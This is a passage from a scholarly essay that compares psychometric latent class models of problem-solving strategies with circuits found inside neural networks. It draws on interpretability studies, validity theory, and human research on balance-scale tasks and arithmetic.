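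These comparisons require researchers to decide in advance which versions to separate. Rai and colleagues therefore also grouped the examples automatically. For each example, they estimated the contribution of every connection and kept the smallest set that accounted for 99% of the total. They compressed each set to 20 numbers and grouped similar examples with k-means, a standard clustering method. The clustering did not use task or version labels.

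When the examples came from different tasks, every group in all three models contained only one task. Within a task, the results were more mixed:

| Model | Versions mixed together | Contents of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names and letters | Separated exactly |
| GPT-2 Small | ABBA, BABA and passive sentences | Mostly separated by name order, with passive sentences in every group |
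| Qwen2.5-7B | ABBA, BABA and passive sentences | Passive sentences separate, both name orders together |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about each of eight boxes | First and last box mostly separate, middle boxes mixed |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Lists with commas and with full stops | Not separated |

The result for name order in GPT-2 Small agrees with that of Franco and colleagues, who used a different tracing method. The groups did not separate commas from full stops, which suggests that a visible difference in the text is not enough to produce separate groups.

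For mixtures within a task, however, Rai and colleagues told the method how many groups to make. The automatic criterion split the examples too finely, producing a median of ten groups when there were two or three versions. Psychometricians have the same difficulty choosing the number of latent classes. The groups separated the two versions in all seven of the clearest cases, and in four the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different versions. Random groups of the same sizes showed some boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clustering was not consistently better than random groups.

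### Different circuits that do the same work

A search for circuits can give different results even when it is repeated on the same kind of prompt. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search itself. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured both. Their models read five random words, a sixth word, ten others and then the first five again, and had to give the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a control mixture that followed natural frequencies. The researchers took three samples from each of these five conditions and ran the search on each sample in five Pythia models, finding 75 circuits in all. They found each circuit by removing connections one at a time whenever this hardly changed the output.

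Most of the variation between circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from repeating the search with new samples, although the circuits looked specialised. On average, only 27% of a circuit's connections occurred in all five conditions. But two circuits from the same condition had an average overlap (one minus the Jaccard distance) of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different conditions.

To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested every circuit on every condition. They also took the core, meaning the connections found in all five conditions, and added the connections found in only one. They compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

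transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on its own condition)

If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should raise accuracy much less on common words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency (the second gain divided by the first) of 97%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%.

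The strict core often fell short of the full circuit's accuracy, reaching only 14% of it in Pythia-1.4B. A broader core, with the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different sets of connections can perform the same task, and that the search keeps a different set each time. The model may have several independent routes to the answer, but the researchers do not consider this proven.

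They also replaced the activity at the last word with activity from another sequence. In the four larger models, the answer followed the other sequence at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same frequency band.

This evidence depends on the tests being able to detect separate mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which one cue required copying from the prompt and another required recalling a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two tasks depended on different components. The average transfer efficiency between the two tasks was −6%, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

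Differences between lists of connections are thus poor evidence of different strategies, even when they are statistically reliable. The groups in Pythia-160M, which Franco and colleagues did not test on each other's prompts, may well differ in their connections but not in their strategies. The result for copying does not rule out different strategies in GPT-2 Small, however, because name order changes which cues lead to the right name, while word frequency does not change what a model has to work out to copy a word.

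### How finely to compare circuits

Suppose a model uses components P, Q and R on two prompts. On the first prompt, P sends a signal to Q, and Q sends one to R. On the second, P sends a signal straight to R, and Q again sends one to R, but along a different direction.

| What the researchers compare | Shared | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Connections | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
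| Signals | 0 of 4 | 1 |

GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers. Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible connections between them and 658,944 possible signals. The groups of prompts were easier to separate by connections than by components, and easiest to separate by signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections, and they acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation at the level of word positions or of features inside a component. Their method could therefore miss a case like head (9,9), where the same component receives different information.

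They did find that a coarser test can make a circuit look better than it is. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the strict core, rather than only the selected ones, the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar dependence on the level of detail across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task, but they were not specific to it, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific but much less consistent from example to example. A researcher who compares whole components could therefore put different tasks in one class, while one who compares neurons could find a new class for almost every prompt.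 Rival descriptions of modular addition also differ in their level of detail. Researchers can check whether a difference between circuits affects the answers by testing each circuit on the other's prompts.

### A class for each respondent and item

If a network's strategy depends on the prompt, the chance that respondent i gets item j right is

P(x_ij = 1) = Σ_s P(s | i, j) × P(x_ij = 1 | s, j)

The sum runs over the strategies s. A model with one strategy class per respondent assumes that each respondent uses the same s on every item. But if P(s | i, j) changes with the item j, the class belongs to the pairing of respondent and item.

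In a hypothetical example, a network can find the right name with either of two strategies. A general cue gives the right answer on 95% of ABBA prompts and 60% of BABA prompts, while a second-item cue gives it on 5% of ABBA prompts and 95% of BABA prompts. A network that uses the general cue for ABBA and the second-item cue for BABA is right 95% of the time on both. So is another network that uses a single strategy with 95% accuracy on each type. If errors are independent, any given pattern of answers has the same probability for both networks, so their answers can't distinguish them, however many items are used.

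Latent class analysis would put both networks in one class and fit their answers perfectly. The latent class model would still be misspecified as an account of strategies, because one of the networks uses two. This would matter if something disabled the second-item cue, because the switching network would then do worse on BABA prompts while the other network's performance stayed the same.

A model that lets respondents switch strategies also has to make the choice depend on the item. In the basic mixed-membership model, each respondent has fixed proportions of strategies and draws one at random for each item. If the switching network sees equal numbers of both orders, it uses each cue half the time. With the success rates above, the mixed-membership model would predict 50% correct on ABBA prompts and 77.5% on BABA prompts, but the network gets 95% on both.

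An analyst cannot estimate that choice separately for every pairing, because each pairing normally yields only one answer. Even with only two strategies, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign them to the 15 wordings that Franco and colleagues used. The analyst would instead have to group items that a network solves in the same way and assign the network a class for each group. The two name orders would be reasonable groups for GPT-2 Small. They would be a poor choice for Pythia-160M, whose circuits vary with the wording, and nobody has yet found suitable groups for Gemma-2 2B.

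## What agreement and disagreement would show

No study discussed so far has both fitted a mixture model to a population of networks and mapped those networks' mechanisms. Together, though, the studies show most of the ways classes and mechanisms could agree or disagree.

| Respondents | What the answers could separate | What researchers found inside | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two balance-scale networks | Torque from addition, on 52 of 625 problems | Connections that fit logarithms in one, units that follow sums in the other | Probable, but without interventions |
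| Transformers tracking permutations | Two procedures, if the analyst records the parity of wrong answers | The same two procedures, confirmed by patching | Good |
| Modular-addition networks | Nothing, since every answer is right | One algorithm or two, depending on the description | Impossible to test with right-or-wrong scores |
| Question-formation models | Two rules, on sentences unlike the training data | An attention head that predicts the rule but is not needed for it | Weak |
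| Language models adding numbers | Models that miss different carries | Many heuristics behind each answer | No single strategy for a class to match |
| GPT-2 Small completing names | Almost nothing, at about 99% correct | Different signals for the two name orders | One class would hide the difference |

The permutation models give the best match, but Li, Guo and Andreas knew the two procedures before they used the errors to sort models. Their result shows that answers can contain enough information to separate two mechanisms. We still don't know whether a mixture model would find the two groups without help.

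Suppose that researchers have sorted 100 networks by mechanism and, separately, by the latent classes fitted to their answers. With invented numbers, the comparison could come out in four ways:

| Result | Networks with mechanism A | Networks with mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Classes match mechanisms | 48 in class 1, 2 in class 2 | 3 in class 1, 47 in class 2 |
| One class covers both mechanisms | 50 in class 1 | 50 in class 1 |
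| Two classes share one mechanism | 60 in class 1, 40 in class 2 | None |
| Classes cut across mechanisms | 27 in class 1, 23 in class 2 | 25 in class 1, 25 in class 2 |

### Classes that match mechanisms

A match would let researchers sort further networks of the same kind by their answers, without patching each one. It would not show that the mechanism causes the difference in the answers. If every network with mechanism A had trained on short sequences and every network with mechanism B on long ones, the classes might reflect the training data and match the mechanisms only because each mechanism occurred with one kind of data. Researchers could test this by training networks with each mechanism on both kinds of data, or by intervening on the mechanism. In the question-formation models, for example, one head predicted which rule a model followed, but ablating it hardly changed the answers.

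A match can also be too easy to get. If researchers describe a mechanism only by the rule the answers follow, the mechanism will match the classes by definition, so the description has to include a step inside the network that they can patch or remove. AIC and BIC often favour different numbers of classes, so an analyst who knows there are two mechanisms can pick whichever index gives two classes. Whoever fits the mixture model should therefore not know the mechanisms.

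### One class for several mechanisms

If networks with two different mechanisms end up in one class, we can safely conclude only that this test did not separate them. Two networks may run the same algorithm with different encodings and give the same answer to every input. No test of their answers could then tell them apart, and a psychometrician can treat them as having the same strategy. If the mechanisms produce different answers to some inputs, the test may have included too few of those inputs, or the scoring may have discarded the difference, as right-or-wrong scoring does with the permutation models.

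When two mechanisms differ moderately in their accuracy on diagnostic items, telling them apart takes many items. Suppose that networks with mechanism A get 90% of the diagnostic items right, networks with mechanism B get 70% right, and the two kinds are equally common. An analyst who knows these rates and classifies each network as well as possible will be right 71% of the time with five diagnostic items, 88% with 20 and 95% with 40.

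Adding items may not help if the problem lies in the statistical model. For example, BIC can favour a single class because the population is small. To check for this, researchers can simulate answers using the success rates of the two known groups. If the mixture model merges the simulated groups too, but separates them in a larger simulated population, the researchers need more networks.

The circuits may also be wrong. Researchers found that the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B had different connections but performed the same function by testing each circuit on the other conditions. Two "mechanisms" that pass such a test belong in one class.

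### Several classes for one mechanism

Networks that run the same computation can fall into two classes if they differ in noise, connection strength, or an earlier step such as how they split numbers into tokens. A second class may also appear because ability is skewed or because one item separates high from low ability unusually sharply, as probably happened with Sen's Korean pupils. The easiest check is to refit the answers with a model that lets items differ in how sharply they separate ability levels and does not assume that ability follows a bell curve.

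If both classes remain, researchers can make small, stepwise changes to the suspected quantity, such as the strength of the distance connections in a balance-scale network. If the networks gradually move from one class to the other, the boundary between the classes only divides a continuum.

But the two classes may be right and the circuit incomplete, because researchers who look for circuits on ordinary items can miss a component that only one class has. If ablating that component removes the difference between the classes' answers, the networks had two mechanisms.

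### Classes that cut across mechanisms

A nearly even spread can arise because both groupings are too unreliable to reproduce, or because both are sound but concern different things. To tell these apart, researchers can fit the classes separately on two halves of the test and search for the circuits separately on two sets of prompts. If each grouping is repeatable and they still disagree, the classes are real but have little to do with the mechanisms as described. They might reflect the tokenizer, the training data or, in word problems, how well a model reads.

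A network that uses different mechanisms for different kinds of item also makes the comparison unreliable, unless researchers compare the groupings separately for each kind. They can also try another level of description, since modular-addition networks that form one group when sorted by overall plan may form thousands when sorted by the frequencies they use.

This freedom to choose the level of description makes lucky matches more likely, because someone who tries ten levels has ten chances to find one that fits. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) required psychologists who revise a theory after a failed prediction to test the revision on new data. For strategy classes, that means testing the revision on new networks.

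### A direct test

Permutation tracking is the most promising task for a direct test because researchers can already steer transformers towards either procedure. They would confirm each network's procedure by patching, then give the networks' answers, including the wrong ones, to an analyst who doesn't know what the procedures are or how many there are.

Once the analyst has fixed the classes, the researchers would alter the mechanism in some of the networks, and the analyst would reclassify those networks using the same classes. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than one after uncontrolled experiences. One of their examples is Porteus's maze test. Patients who had had brain operations did worse on it but were unimpaired on conventional verbal tests, so Porteus argued that the maze was the better measure of planfulness.

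In a parity-associative network, researchers could ablate the early heads that attend to odd permutations. The network's wrong answers should then have the right parity only about half the time, and it should no longer be classified as parity-associative. The ablation would not have given it the associative procedure, so the analyst should also report how well its answers fit its new class.

Researchers would need to check that the change of class is specific to ablating the parity heads. If they ablate other heads and accuracy falls by the same amount, the network should stay in its class. It should also stay there if extra training on the test's own items raises its score without altering the parity computation. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their work at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

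### Measuring the agreement

In this invented example, researchers have trained 50 networks with each procedure, and the analyst has found two classes:

| Procedure confirmed by patching | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 45 | 5 |
| Parity-associative | 10 | 40 |

The classes match the procedures for 85 of the 100 networks, but some would match by chance. Class 1 contains 55 networks and class 2 contains 45. If the classes had nothing to do with the procedures, the expected agreement would be 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

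kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.84. Kappa depends on how common each procedure is. If 90 networks were associative and 10 parity-associative, with the same error rates, agreement would rise to 89% but kappa would fall to 0.53.

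The software numbers the classes arbitrarily, so researchers have to match each class to a procedure. Choosing the pairing with the higher agreement makes the result look slightly better than it is. If a coin flip assigned each network to a class, the better pairing would give 54% agreement on average with 100 networks and 59% with 20. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the pairing on half of the networks and calculating kappa on the other half.

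The 15 mismatched networks may be more informative than kappa. If their class probabilities are close to one half, the test probably had too few diagnostic items. If the probabilities are close to zero or one, either the mixture model or the patching is wrong, and researchers should patch those networks again with new sequences.

### How many networks the test needs

Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, simulated 158,400 data sets with 100 to 5,000 test-takers and 10, 30 or 50 items. They concluded that the simplest mixture model for right-or-wrong answers needs more than 2,000 test-takers to give stable estimates of item difficulty. They recommend at least 3,000 if items also differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test-takers, and 5,000 if the model allows for guessing as well.

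Even a sample of 2,000 was large enough only when the classes had the same average ability. When the averages differed by 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0, the smallest errors in difficulty were about 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48, far above the target of 0.10. Each error is about half the difference in average ability, as one would expect if the software set the average in both classes to zero and shifted one class's difficulties to compensate. If so, the order of difficulty within each class would not change, and a larger sample would not remove the error.

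Assigning test-takers to the right class requires a smaller sample. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 1,000 test-takers and depended more on test length. With the simplest model, two classes and 50 items, accuracy was at least 99% at every sample size, including 100. With 10 items, it was usually below 90%.

However, Sen and Cohen made the task easier than it would be in practice. They gave the software the number of classes and started its search from the true difficulties. With 500 test-takers or fewer, the software often failed to reach a solution, and they kept only the data sets for which it succeeded. Nearly all their items also separated the classes well. On the 10-item test, a person of average ability would get the first item right 61% of the time in one class and 19% in the other, and the gap was about as large on most of the other items. By contrast, few balance-scale problems distinguish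 torque from addition.

Researchers could probably train 2,000 small networks for a direct test, since one modular-addition study trained at least 703. They would also have to lengthen the test, because Sen found that large samples on short tests can make false classes more likely. If they already know what each mechanism predicts, they can fix the success rates in advance and classify even a single network. That would show whether they can identify known mechanisms from the answers, but not whether they could discover those mechanisms with a mixture model.

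Large language models are harder to use because many of them are related. Developers fine-tune, compress or merge a few base models, and the new models inherit training data, tokenizers and often errors. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the number of independent respondents that such a population is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of models, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between members of a family. With 2,000 models in 20 families of 100 and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of models is about 65.

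Related models can also create false classes. A mixture model assumes that respondents answer independently, given their class and ability. If the models in one family share a gap in their training data, the analysis may identify that family as a class. Related models probably share mechanisms too, so the classes could match the mechanisms only because both follow family membership. Researchers could check this by comparing models within a family, or by applying the classes to a family left out of the fit.

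### How good circuits are as a criterion

Kappa measures agreement with the patching results, which can also be wrong. Suppose the mixture model and the circuit search each put 90% of the networks in the right group, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the networks, even if each strategy class corresponded exactly to one mechanism. With two groups of equal size, kappa would be only 0.64. The 85% in the invented example would then be about as good as anyone could expect.

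Researchers also need to decide when two networks have the same circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes that circuits can match in what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, or which region of weight space they occupy. Trott compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. In most seeds, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. Grouping networks by the heads' position would therefore separate networks that grouping by training stage would put together. For strategy classes, what a circuit does and how it connects to other components matter most, since a head's place within its layer is arbitrary.

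In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how similar attention heads are across copies of a model trained from different random seeds. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each larger one. For each head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Copies of deeper models differed more in their middle layers. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than others in the same layer.

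So the heads that matter most for identifying a mechanism may vary between seeds. The strategies may still be the same, because different attention patterns can deliver the same information. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output, was more stable than the heads. Researchers who patch this stream, as Li, Guo and Andreas did, can follow the information without first matching heads across networks. Training with weight decay also made the heads more consistent, which would be useful in a direct test.

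A criterion can become more trustworthy over time, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. At first its readings had to agree roughly with how hot things felt, but it proved better than touch because observers agreed on the readings and the readings revealed more regular laws. Researchers likewise accept a circuit at first partly because it reproduces a network's answers. They would have reason to trust it more than the answers if independent teams found the same circuit in the same network and used it to predict errors on new kinds of item. Until then, they should search for circuits and fit classes on different items, so that a chance error in the answers does not affect both groupings.

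### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists would interpret a mismatch differently because they disagree about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that for a test to be valid, the attribute it measures must exist and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the results. On this view, the mechanism determines whether latent classes are valid as strategy classes. They are valid only if networks differ in strategy and those differences cause them to fall into different classes.

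Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), explains why correlation cannot replace causation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but weighing people does not measure their height. Similarly, a kappa of 0.95 would not make the classes valid if altering the mechanism never changed a network's class. If altering it did change the class, the 15 errors in the invented example would not make the classes invalid, because Borsboom separates whether a test measures something from how precisely it does so. Finding a single class in a population with one mechanism would not be a failure either, just as a metre stick still measures length when all the rods are equally long.

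This account suits strategies better than it suits intelligence. Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, not that a person's intelligence causes that person's score. For strategies, the claim about individuals also makes sense, because a network carries out a strategy on each item and researchers can interrupt that process.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal account demands too much of language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or theory of mind as an internal attribute, and interpretability researchers have mostly explained much narrower behaviours. The objection is serious for broad capabilities but weaker for strategies such as tracking parity, which are narrow enough for researchers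 to find and alter.

Freiesleben prefers the account of Cronbach and Meehl, in which a concept gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of laws that connects it to other concepts and to observations. Members of the parity-associative class, for example, should learn more slowly, fail on shorter sequences and make errors that have the right parity. If they do, the concept is useful even before anyone finds a circuit. The circuit would be further evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people work through a test to learn what their scores depend on.

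On this account, a mismatch may mean that the test does not measure the concept, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was faulty. Researchers may also need to split the concept, for example into parity-associative networks and those that track parity and guess the rest. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This makes sense when a test has three diagnostic items, but less sense when the circuit comes from a single search.

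Borsboom objects that psychological theories are too vague to pick out one concept. For example, many traits besides intelligence go with more general knowledge and less crime. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give the same language model many more tests than they can give a person, and so build a denser web of relations. This reply is even stronger for strategies, because a strategy can predict a separate success rate for each type of item. But Freiesleben also assumes that causal structures, where they exist, will produce systematic correlations between scores. The modular-addition networks are a counterexample. They answer every item correctly, so their scores don't vary and cannot correlate with anything, however much the networks differ inside.

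Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, by contrast, apply validity to the interpretations and uses of scores. Messick defined it in 1989 as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions based on scores. Kane asks test users to set out their reasoning as an argument and examine each assumption. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine learning. In this version, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

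Suppose some networks in a class use one mechanism and the rest use another, but all of them fail on sums with a distant carry. A developer could still use the class to decide which models need a calculator, but a researcher could not assume that a circuit found in one member exists in the others. For Messick and Kane, this mismatch between class and mechanism would count against the researcher's conclusion but not the developer's decision.

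Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this use of the word "validity" combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a particular purpose. Here, finding two mechanisms in a class changes what membership means, but whether to give its members a calculator depends on how often they fail and what the calculator costs.

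## What the machine cases say about strategy classes in people

Psychologists cannot patch a pupil's neurons, but besides checking answers, they can time people, ask them how they solved a problem, scan their brains and even briefly disturb one brain area. How much studying neural networks adds depends on what psychologists cannot learn about people's strategies with these methods.

### Response times

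Response times can separate strategies that always give the same answers. For example, some children seem to solve balance-scale problems by adding weight and distance on each side. Another proposal, the buggy rule, gives the same answers. Under this rule, a child imagines sliding one stack of weights until both stacks are equally far from the pivot, and adds or removes one weight for each peg the stack moves.

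In the earlier problem with five weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 3 on the right, a child who adds weight and distance on each side will wrongly pick the left. A child who slides the right-hand stack two pegs inwards, and counts two extra weights to compensate, compares five with four and also picks the left. The two rules give the same answer on every problem, but sliding should take longer when the stacks' distances from the centre differ more, while the time needed to add should not depend much on that difference.

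*What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003) reports a computerised test of 191 people aged 6 to 22. Their response times fit the buggy rule better than addition. The times also supported a surprising prediction from Siegler's theory, that young adults should be slower than children on certain problems. An adult who compares torques has more to work out than a child who uses Rule I, which compares only the numbers of weights.

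The response times also changed the description of Rule II. Its users seem to take in the distances on every problem but don't always apply them correctly. Siegler had supposed that they look at distance only when the weights are equal.

More recent models analyse answers and times together. *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children’s problem-solving*, from 2025, infers a child's strategy on each arithmetic problem. The model assumes that the child first tries to remember the answer. If this takes too long, the child may keep trying, start counting, or break the problem into easier ones. It treats each strategy as a drift diffusion process, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the simplest version of such a process, with an average rate v, a threshold a and a standard amount of noise,

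P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

average time = (a/v) × (exp(2va) − 1) / (exp(2va) + 1)

Suppose two respondents use the same process but differ in the strength of their evidence (v) and in their caution (a). A respondent with v = 1 and a = 1 is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. One with v = 0.5 and a = 2 is also right 88% of the time but takes 3.05 units. Their times easily distinguish them, though their answers alone cannot. A fast class and a slow class may therefore share a strategy.

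In practice, the times for different strategies also overlap. In the brain-imaging study *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, people solved simple multiplications and subtractions. They took an average of 1.98 seconds for answers they said they retrieved from memory and 2.26 seconds for those they said they calculated, with a standard deviation of 0.39 seconds for each. If both sets of times followed bell curves and the strategies were equally common, the best cut-off would classify only 64% of the answers correctly.

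### Rules on paper, graded answers online

In *The balance-scale task revisited*, Hofman, Visser and colleagues built statistical models for both sides of the old balance-scale dispute. Their rule-based latent class model requires all items of one type to be equally hard within a class. Their hybrid model lets the chance of each answer also depend on a quantity such as the torque difference. They used BIC to compare the two models on answers from a paper test and an online learning game.

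| | Paper test | Online game |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the data set | 779 | 808 |
| Better latent class model | Rule-based | Hybrid |
| Number of classes | 9 | 4 |
| Classes that clearly followed a rule | 6 | 0 |
| Average membership probability | 0.95 for Rule I, 0.56 to 0.77 for the others | 0.58 to 0.64 |

If the fitted model is correct, an average membership probability of 0.58 means about 42% of the children assigned to that class belong in another one. The figure for the Rule I class on the paper test is 5%.

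In the game, children had 20 seconds per item, saw after each answer whether it was right, and were rewarded for fast correct answers. Hofman and colleagues suggest that these conditions led children to combine weight and distance instead of following a rule. But the two groups of children also differed in experience, as most of those who played the game had practised beforehand, answering an average of 800 items each. Age predicted class membership on the paper test, and practice predicted it in the game.

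The children also took about eight days on average to complete the online items and received feedback throughout. A child who changed rules partway through would fit neither rule well and could look like someone who used a graded strategy all along. *Latent Class Analysis of 6 to 15-Year-Old Chinese Children's Rule Use* points out that the method cannot easily check for such changes. People may also adapt their strategies to the items. Across five experiments with balance beams, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) found that neither rules nor mental simulation alone explained people's predictions, and that people adjusted their mix of the two to the problems they met.

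Hofman and colleagues did not enter their weighted-sum model in the same contest. They fitted it to each child separately:

θ = α × (weights on the left − weights on the right) + (1 − α) × (distance on the left − distance on the right)

The child answers "balance" if θ is close enough to zero, and otherwise picks the side θ indicates. If children differed only in degree, the values of α should form a single peak. On the paper test, 36% of the children had an α of 1, as if they ignored distance, and many others were near 0.5. Online, only 4% had an α of 1. Hofman and colleagues conclude that some differences between children are qualitative.

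The peak at 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates of α come only from conflict items, where weight and distance favour different sides. In the simplified network described earlier, b = 0.6 corresponds to α = 0.83. On a scale with five pegs and up to five weights, that network picks the side with more weights on every conflict item, as it would with α = 1. A child who pays some attention to distance can therefore give the same answers on these items as one who ignores it, and a continuum of α values between 0.83 and 1 could appear as a single peak. Distance items, which have equal weights on both sides, would help tell these children apart.

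### Self-reports and brain scans

Tenison, Fincham and Anderson combined solution times, brain imaging and people's own accounts in a 2014 study of arithmetic. They found four classes of solutions, which they interpreted as slow calculation, faster calculation, slow retrieval and fast retrieval. In *Detecting Changes in Math Strategy Use During Learning*, Tenison and Anderson (2014) then followed 20 students as they practised.

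The students learned an invented operation in which 11$4 means 11 + 10 + 9 + 8 = 38. Over six brain scans, they saw three problems 36 times each and 18 others twice each. During three of the scans, they also said after every problem whether they had retrieved the answer, calculated it or done some of both. Afterwards, they solved problems on paper and wrote down how they had solved them.

Tenison and Anderson trained a classifier to distinguish practised from new problems by brain activity. They then fitted a mixture model to its scores, the solution times and the written explanations, and used the reports from during the scans as a check. The model sorted the solutions into three groups:

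| | Fast retrieval | Slow retrieval | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.3 s | 2.5 s | 7 s |
| Students reported retrieval | 97% | 77.8% | 13.8% |
| Students reported some of both | 0.8% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Students reported calculation | 1.6% | 8.5% | 67.5% |

The students distinguished a mixed strategy that did not appear in the model's results. Those results included two kinds of retrieval that the students did not report. Tenison and Anderson conclude that the distinctions people make differ from those in the underlying processes.

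However, the two kinds of retrieval may be an artefact of the model. It first produced six groups because it assumed that times and brain scores were independent within a group, when they were strongly correlated. After Tenison and Anderson merged the two measures into one scale, the model found three groups. But students get faster gradually as they practise, and a mixture model can split a gradual change into two groups. The brain scores don't rule this out, because the classifier learned to recognise practised problems, and practice may change more than the use of memory.

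People can also be wrong about how they solve very simple sums, such as 3 + 2. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* timed 91 adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, which psychologists generally assumed people remember. The times rose steadily with both numbers, as they would if people were moving along a mental number line. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, argue that adults count so quickly on these sums that they mistake counting for remembering.

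Psychologists disagree about whether people solve small additions by retrieving the answers from memory. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply to criticism by Chen and Campbell. The dispute is hard to settle because longer solution times for larger numbers are evidence against people's reports of retrieval only if retrieval would not also take longer for those numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but researchers could check its explanation against the pathways that produced the answer.

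Self-reports still contain useful information. Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, found that people's reported strategies predicted their performance on additions and multiplications better than objective features of the problems did. Other tests need neither self-reports nor response times. In *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition*, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol asked people to recognise the numbers they had just added, reasoning that calculating disturbs the memory of those numbers more than retrieval does. Their results suggest that adults generally calculate sums of medium-sized numbers but that highly skilled people can retrieve them.

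Most brain imaging shows where brain activity accompanies a strategy, but not whether the answer depends on that activity. *Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach*, for example, scanned 107 students while they answered physics questions whose wrong options matched common misconceptions. It looked for links between their brain activity and their accuracy, strategies and ideas about physics.

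Magnetic stimulation lets researchers intervene in the human brain. *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex* used repeated magnetic pulses on a region involved in arithmetic and took people's reported strategies into account. But the pulses affect a huge number of neurons at once. If answers get slower or worse, the region probably contributes to them, but the experiment cannot show which step it carries out. In an AI model, researchers can change one component's activity at one word and leave everything else alone.

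### What a network adds

Researchers can also control experiments on networks better than experiments on people. They can copy a trained network exactly, change one copy and give both the same item. If both copies use the same random numbers, any difference in their answers comes from the change. In human studies, researchers have to compare different people or the same person at different times.

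They can also retest a network without teaching it anything. Tenison and Anderson's students got faster each time they saw a problem again, so their 36th answer to it may have come from a different strategy than their first. Tenison and Anderson found no sign that asking about strategies changed how the students worked, but a list of possible strategies can suggest new ones to people. A network with fixed weights that starts each item afresh has no memory of earlier tests. If it picks its answers partly at random, 1,000 runs on one item are enough to estimate a success rate of 50% to within about three percentage points.

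These advantages apply to studying one network. A thousand runs of that network are not equivalent to a thousand pupils, because the runs all use the same weights.

### From the method's failures to people

A study of networks could support two quite different claims about people. The first, about method, is that if mixture models fail to recover known mechanisms in networks, psychologists cannot assume that the models recover people's mechanisms under similar conditions. The second, about the mind, is that people use the mechanisms found in networks.

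The claim about the method can hold even if networks don't think like people. Psychometricians already test mixture models on simulated answers, as van der Maas and colleagues did, but a simulation contains only the complications its designers thought of. A trained network can violate a mixture model's assumptions in ways nobody planned, and researchers can look inside the network to see why the classes were wrong.

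One objection is that mixture models might fail on networks for reasons that do not apply to people. That is possible, so the cause of each failure matters:

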